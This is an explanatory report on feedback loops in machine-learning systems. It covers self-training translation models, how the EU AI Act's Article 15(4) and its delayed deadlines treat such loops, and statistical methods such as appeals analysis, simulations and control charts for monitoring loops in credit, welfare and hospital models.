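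Some developers deliberately train a model on its own translations because human translations are scarce. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that translates English into another language and back, and earns a reward if the result resembles the original. The paper warns that this can reinforce systematic errors, including the use of the wrong dialect. The reward can't detect a mistake that the system makes in both directions. If the system always uses the wrong word for "seal" and always translates that word back as "seal", it still earns the reward. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) similarly warns that small language models trained on translated web pages may reproduce patterns in that text.

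### Tests with the same fault

Machine-made text can also distort the tests that should reveal these problems. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes how researchers gave a model further training in Greek and tested it on mathematics problems, most of them translated by a commercial model from the same family that had produced the training data. The original model solved 95.6 percent of the human-translated problems but only 90.7 percent of the machine-translated ones. The three retrained versions did slightly better on the machine translations, apparently because they had learned that model family's style of Greek. Retraining seemed to have helped on the full test, but the original model still did better on the human translations.

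*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar distortion in a common translation test based on Wikipedia sentences. After a language model rewrote the sentences, translation systems mostly scored higher, and sometimes a different system scored highest. A developer who relies on such a test could release a worse system for a small language and believe it was better. The Greek researchers noticed their error because they had kept 250 human translations for comparison, which they say cost almost nothing.

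Human translations can also improve the training data. *SMOL* (2025) provides professional translations for 115 under-represented languages. Its creators found only enthusiasm among the speakers they consulted, but caution that some community members may not want technology to support their language. They also worry that people will overestimate the quality of the resulting machine translations, which could explain much of the bad Greenlandic text.

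Inuit developers in Canada are continuing to build tools for Inuktitut, a language related to Greenlandic, and want them to remain community-owned to guard against malicious uses of AI (Baker, 2026, *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*). Ownership would also let speakers decide which texts a system learns from, though they would still need enough people to write and check those texts. The Greenlandic Wikipedia never had enough people to do this, and any articles worth keeping will move to Wikimedia's Incubator, a site for trial editions, in case a community forms later.

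## The European rule on feedback loops and how loops can be monitored

An operator has little reason to look for a feedback loop that makes it money, or for mistaken refusals it never hears about. The European Union will soon require some companies and public bodies to do so. Its main law on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), mentions feedback loops in Article 15(4).

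### What Article 15(4) requires

The clause applies only to high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as some AI built into products such as medical devices. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 percent of all AI systems are high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and brings it into use, and fewer fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

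The clause, published in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" once they are on the market or in use. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will affect the system's later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any remaining feedback loops, but the law does not list these measures.

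*The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes an earlier, narrower draft of the rule. That draft referred to outputs "used as an input", which best fits a system that learns directly from its own output, such as a translation system trained on its own translations. The final text also covers outputs that only influence later input, so it can apply to a lender whose refusals determine which repayment records exist.

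Article 10 also requires providers to examine the data used to train and test a high-risk system for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This duty applies especially where a system's outputs affect its later inputs. Providers must then take steps against the biases they find.

The Act also requires human oversight, partly to reduce risks to fundamental rights. Oversight can weaken a loop, for instance when a doctor distrusts a wrong prediction and treats the patient anyway. But a recruiter who reviews only the applicants a model recommends won't notice the good ones it left out.

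The provider must keep monitoring a system after it is in use. According to Recital 155, an explanatory passage reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this monitoring is key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. However, the recital excludes sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities from the monitoring. A company that sells patrol software may therefore never learn where officers went, and it would need that information to correct its crime data.

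### When the duty takes effect

As of December 2026, Article 15(4) does not yet apply. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set the new dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

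| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and law enforcement | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

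The exemption for existing systems weakens the rule, because models that have been in use for years have had the most time to shape their own data. A private lender could keep using such a model indefinitely without becoming subject to the rule. It is unclear whether retraining the same formula on new data would count as a significant change in design.

The delay has not satisfied critics who find the Act too demanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly gained time.

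### Three systems under the same wording

Suppose a credit model updates itself after every repayment or default. Article 15(4) clearly covers this model, because it continues to learn and its refusals affect the data it learns from. The bank could comply by approving some applicants at random or by weighting its data. It could also stop the automatic updates, but it might then retrain the model by hand on the same one-sided records.

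The clause is harder to apply to a model that staff retrain once a year, as Rotterdam did with its welfare model. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the clause as applying to systems that learn during use (online learning), which leaves open whether it covers systems that people retrain by hand. A provider could argue that its model stays fixed all year and that each new version is a separate product. A regulator could reply that the clause sets no minimum speed for learning and doesn't require automatic updates. The regulator's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because yearly retraining can produce the same loop as daily retraining, only more slowly.

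Whether a retrained system "continues to learn" matters less because Article 10 either way requires the provider to examine the training set for bias each time it retrains the system. But a provider could carefully examine the loans it approved and learn nothing about the applicants it refused.

The third system doesn't continue to learn, but it changes the people it scores. Virginia's sentencing tool worked this way, because a prison term that followed a high score could raise the person's next score. This matches the law's description of a feedback loop, since an output influences a later input. But Article 15(4) doesn't apply to such a tool, because it covers only systems that continue to learn.

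Nolte and colleagues point out that models trained offline can also cause loops, which may fall under Article 15(1). That paragraph requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout a system's life. This requirement offers weak protection against self-fulfilling predictions, which can stay accurate because of the harm they do. The Article 9 duty to manage risks fits better because it covers foreseeable risks to fundamental rights for as long as the system is in use. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to the system's decisions.

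Meding finds it unclear why the Act regulates biased data in general but biased outputs only where there is a feedback loop. He also notes that providers may not know how a customer will use their system, so tests by the provider alone can miss problems. With patrol software, for instance, the loop depends on where the police department sends its officers and which crimes it enters into the software.

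Technical standards could settle some of these questions. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, and a provider that follows an officially listed standard can presume that it complies. As of July 2026, no such standard existed for Article 15, according to *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the article's general wording makes detailed standards necessary. But Meding warns that standards must stay within the law and can create a false sense of safety. A standard could explain what "continue to learn" means, but it could hardly extend the clause to systems that do not continue to learn.

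The United States relies more on voluntary guidelines for managing risk, according to *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. But discrimination law is binding, and the case against Workday shows that applicants can use it against a supplier of screening software. According to O'Neil, many new state laws will also require audits. A large difference in selection rates can prompt an American investigation, whether or not a loop caused the difference. The European clause is narrower, but it requires a provider to deal with the risk of a loop before anyone has shown that the loop did harm.

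### What an operator could monitor

An operator can start by calculating how much of its training data depends on the model's earlier decisions. Suppose a bank fits its first model to 10,000 loans that staff approved without a model, then adds 2,000 model-approved loans a year. After five years, half of its records depend on the model if it keeps them all, and all of them do if it drops the oldest 2,000 each year. A high share shows that a feedback loop is possible, but does not show that it is causing harm.

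To calculate this share, the bank has to record why each case has a label, for example because the model approved the loan or because the bank approved it at random. Without such records, nobody can pick out the random cases later, as journalists found with Rotterdam's training data. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 15(4) into similar questions for employers, such as which outputs and human decisions a system learns from after its release.

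An operator should also compare selection and error rates between groups over time. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, recommends reassessing fairness at fixed intervals and justifying the length of those intervals. A single check is not enough, as the reversals in the Baltimore policing simulations show.

Monitoring only selection rates can miss a loop. If a college always admits 40 percent of applicants from one group, but the group's applications fall from 1,000 to 600, admissions fall from 400 to 240. The college would have to track applications as well. A lender's error rates are incomplete for a different reason, which is that they cover only the applicants it approved.

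Comparing groups may require sensitive data, such as ethnicity. The Digital Omnibus lets both providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This protects privacy but could make it harder to track a slow loop for ten years. An operator could still keep yearly totals for each group after deleting the individual records.

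Random samples give a better measure of errors if the operator can determine the right answer, as a welfare office often can. The office should draw a new sample in the same way each year and compare the results. It would need about 1,050 cases a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5 to 8 percent. To detect the same rise within one group, it would need that many cases from that group.

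### What appeals reveal

Appeals reveal errors with little extra work, because the people affected do some of the checking. But they can mislead if some groups appeal more readily than others. In the example below, a welfare office wrongly refuses the same number of people in two groups. It grants 80 percent of justified appeals and no unjustified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People refused | 1,000 | 1,000 |
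| Wrongly refused | 200 | 200 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 60 | 10 |
| Rightly refused people who appeal | 80 | 8 |
| Successful appeals | 48 | 8 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 34% | 44% |

The office makes the same number of mistakes in both groups, but appeals data can make either group look worse treated. Group A has six times as many successful appeals, while a larger share of group B's appeals succeed. If the office corrects its training data only after successful appeals, it will fix 48 wrong labels for group A and 8 for group B, so the next model may favour the group that complains more.

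People may fail to appeal because they don't know a model was involved, can't find the right documents or expect the office to ignore them. A falling appeal rate can mean that the system has improved, that people have given up or that the appeals process has changed. In Washington's schools, successful appeals almost stopped in the second year, but this doesn't show that the ratings had become more accurate.

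The office could review a random sample of unchallenged refusals to learn about the missing appeals. The review can find a wrong income figure or a misread document, but for a lender it can't replace exploratory loans.

### Simulating a loop before release

A simulation can reveal a possible loop before it affects anyone. The operator simulates several years of the planned system's use, varying the assumptions about how people respond and how often the system retrains. The operator can then check whether its monitoring would detect a loop, and how many people the system would harm before then. For instance, a city could test whether a yearly review would catch a shift in police patrols that takes 75 weeks to complete.

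A simulation's results depend on the behaviour it assumes, so a reassuring result doesn't replace monitoring. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, cites research showing that loops may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time. The operator should therefore compare early data from the real system with the simulation's assumptions and run the simulation again if they don't match.

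### Why ordinary accuracy monitoring misleads

Monitoring a model by checking whether its predictions come true, as many operators would, can fail when people act on those predictions. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts which patients will have to return within 30 days of going home. Doctors who see the prediction can book a follow-up appointment after five days, which may prevent the return.

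Suppose the model flags 200 patients. Half are frail and have a 70 percent chance of returning without follow-up, while the others have a 30 percent chance. If nobody got a follow-up, 100 of the 200 would return, so the model's flags would be right 50 percent of the time. Doctors book follow-ups for 95 of the frail patients and 60 of the others. Of the 45 patients without one, about 15 or 16 return, or 34 percent. The hospital might conclude that the model had become much worse, although it had not changed.

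Leaving out the patients with follow-ups did not solve the problem, because the doctors had not chosen them at random. The hospital can correct for this by weighting the remaining patients, as a tax office does with uneven audits. A frail patient had a 5 percent chance of getting no follow-up, so each frail patient without one counts 20 times. The other patients had a 40 percent chance, so each of them without a follow-up counts two and a half times. The estimate is then 50 percent again, but it is imprecise because half of the weight comes from only five frail patients.

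The correction works only if the records show what influenced the doctors and if some patients of every kind get no follow-up. Feng and colleagues note that the second condition is more likely to fail when the model is accurate. If doctors trust it so much that they give every frail patient a follow-up, weighting cannot be used to estimate what would have happened to those patients without one. The hospital could instead assign follow-ups at random with known probabilities, but some patients would then miss an appointment they needed.

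Monitoring also has to raise an alarm soon after a model gets worse. Feng and colleagues use a control chart, a method from factory quality control that adds up small shortfalls until they become too large to blame on chance. In simplified form, the chart tracks

C(t) = the largest value, over all starting points τ, of Σ (c − aᵢ), summed over flagged patients from τ to t.

Here c is the lowest acceptable share of correct flags, and aᵢ is 1 if patient i would have returned without a follow-up and 0 otherwise. In practice, the hospital estimates aᵢ using the weights. It tries every starting point because it doesn't know when the problem began. If c is 0.48 and the true share falls to 0.40, each flagged patient adds 0.08 on average. With an alarm limit of 20, the hospital would notice after about 250 flagged patients.

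Feng and colleagues compared this chart with two stricter ones in simulations where patients' risks suddenly changed. One tracked the share of correct predictions in groups chosen in advance. The other checked whether predictions were too extreme for any group, such as a predicted risk of 90 percent when only 70 percent of the patients return. They tested all three with random follow-ups and with follow-ups chosen by doctors, along with a chart that ignored the doctors' response to the model.

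The uncorrected chart gave the fastest warning when risks changed for all patients, partly because the doctors' response had already lowered the model's apparent accuracy before the change, but it was among the slowest in other simulations. The check for extreme predictions was consistently the best of the corrected methods, and its advantage tended to be larger when the change was small or affected fewer patients. However, it can raise an alarm about a small group for which the model was never accurate.

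Assigning follow-ups at random sped up detection when the risk changed for patients with a follow-up, but slowed it when the risk changed for those without one. Doctors normally left most patients without a follow-up, so ordinary records contained more information about these patients than records from random assignment did. For this hospital model, Feng and colleagues consider it reasonable to check for extreme predictions using ordinary records, as long as those records include everything that affected the doctors' choices.

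These charts can show that a model has become less accurate despite the doctors' response, but they don't show whether its predictions are changing outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes testing that directly. The operator sets aside some cases, for instance 500 of every 10,000, for an experiment that gives a yes-or-no answer, and repeats the experiment at intervals because the answer may change. This test would help with a sentencing tool that is never retrained, but it would not detect a loop in which refusals only hide outcomes from the lender.

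Such experiments cost money and can affect the people in them, so an operator has to decide where they are worthwhile. Fybish and Susnjak suggest considering both how strongly a model's predictions influence outcomes and how serious the consequences are. A score that decides who gets intensive care could rank high on both, which would make testing it urgent but randomly varying its predictions hard to justify.
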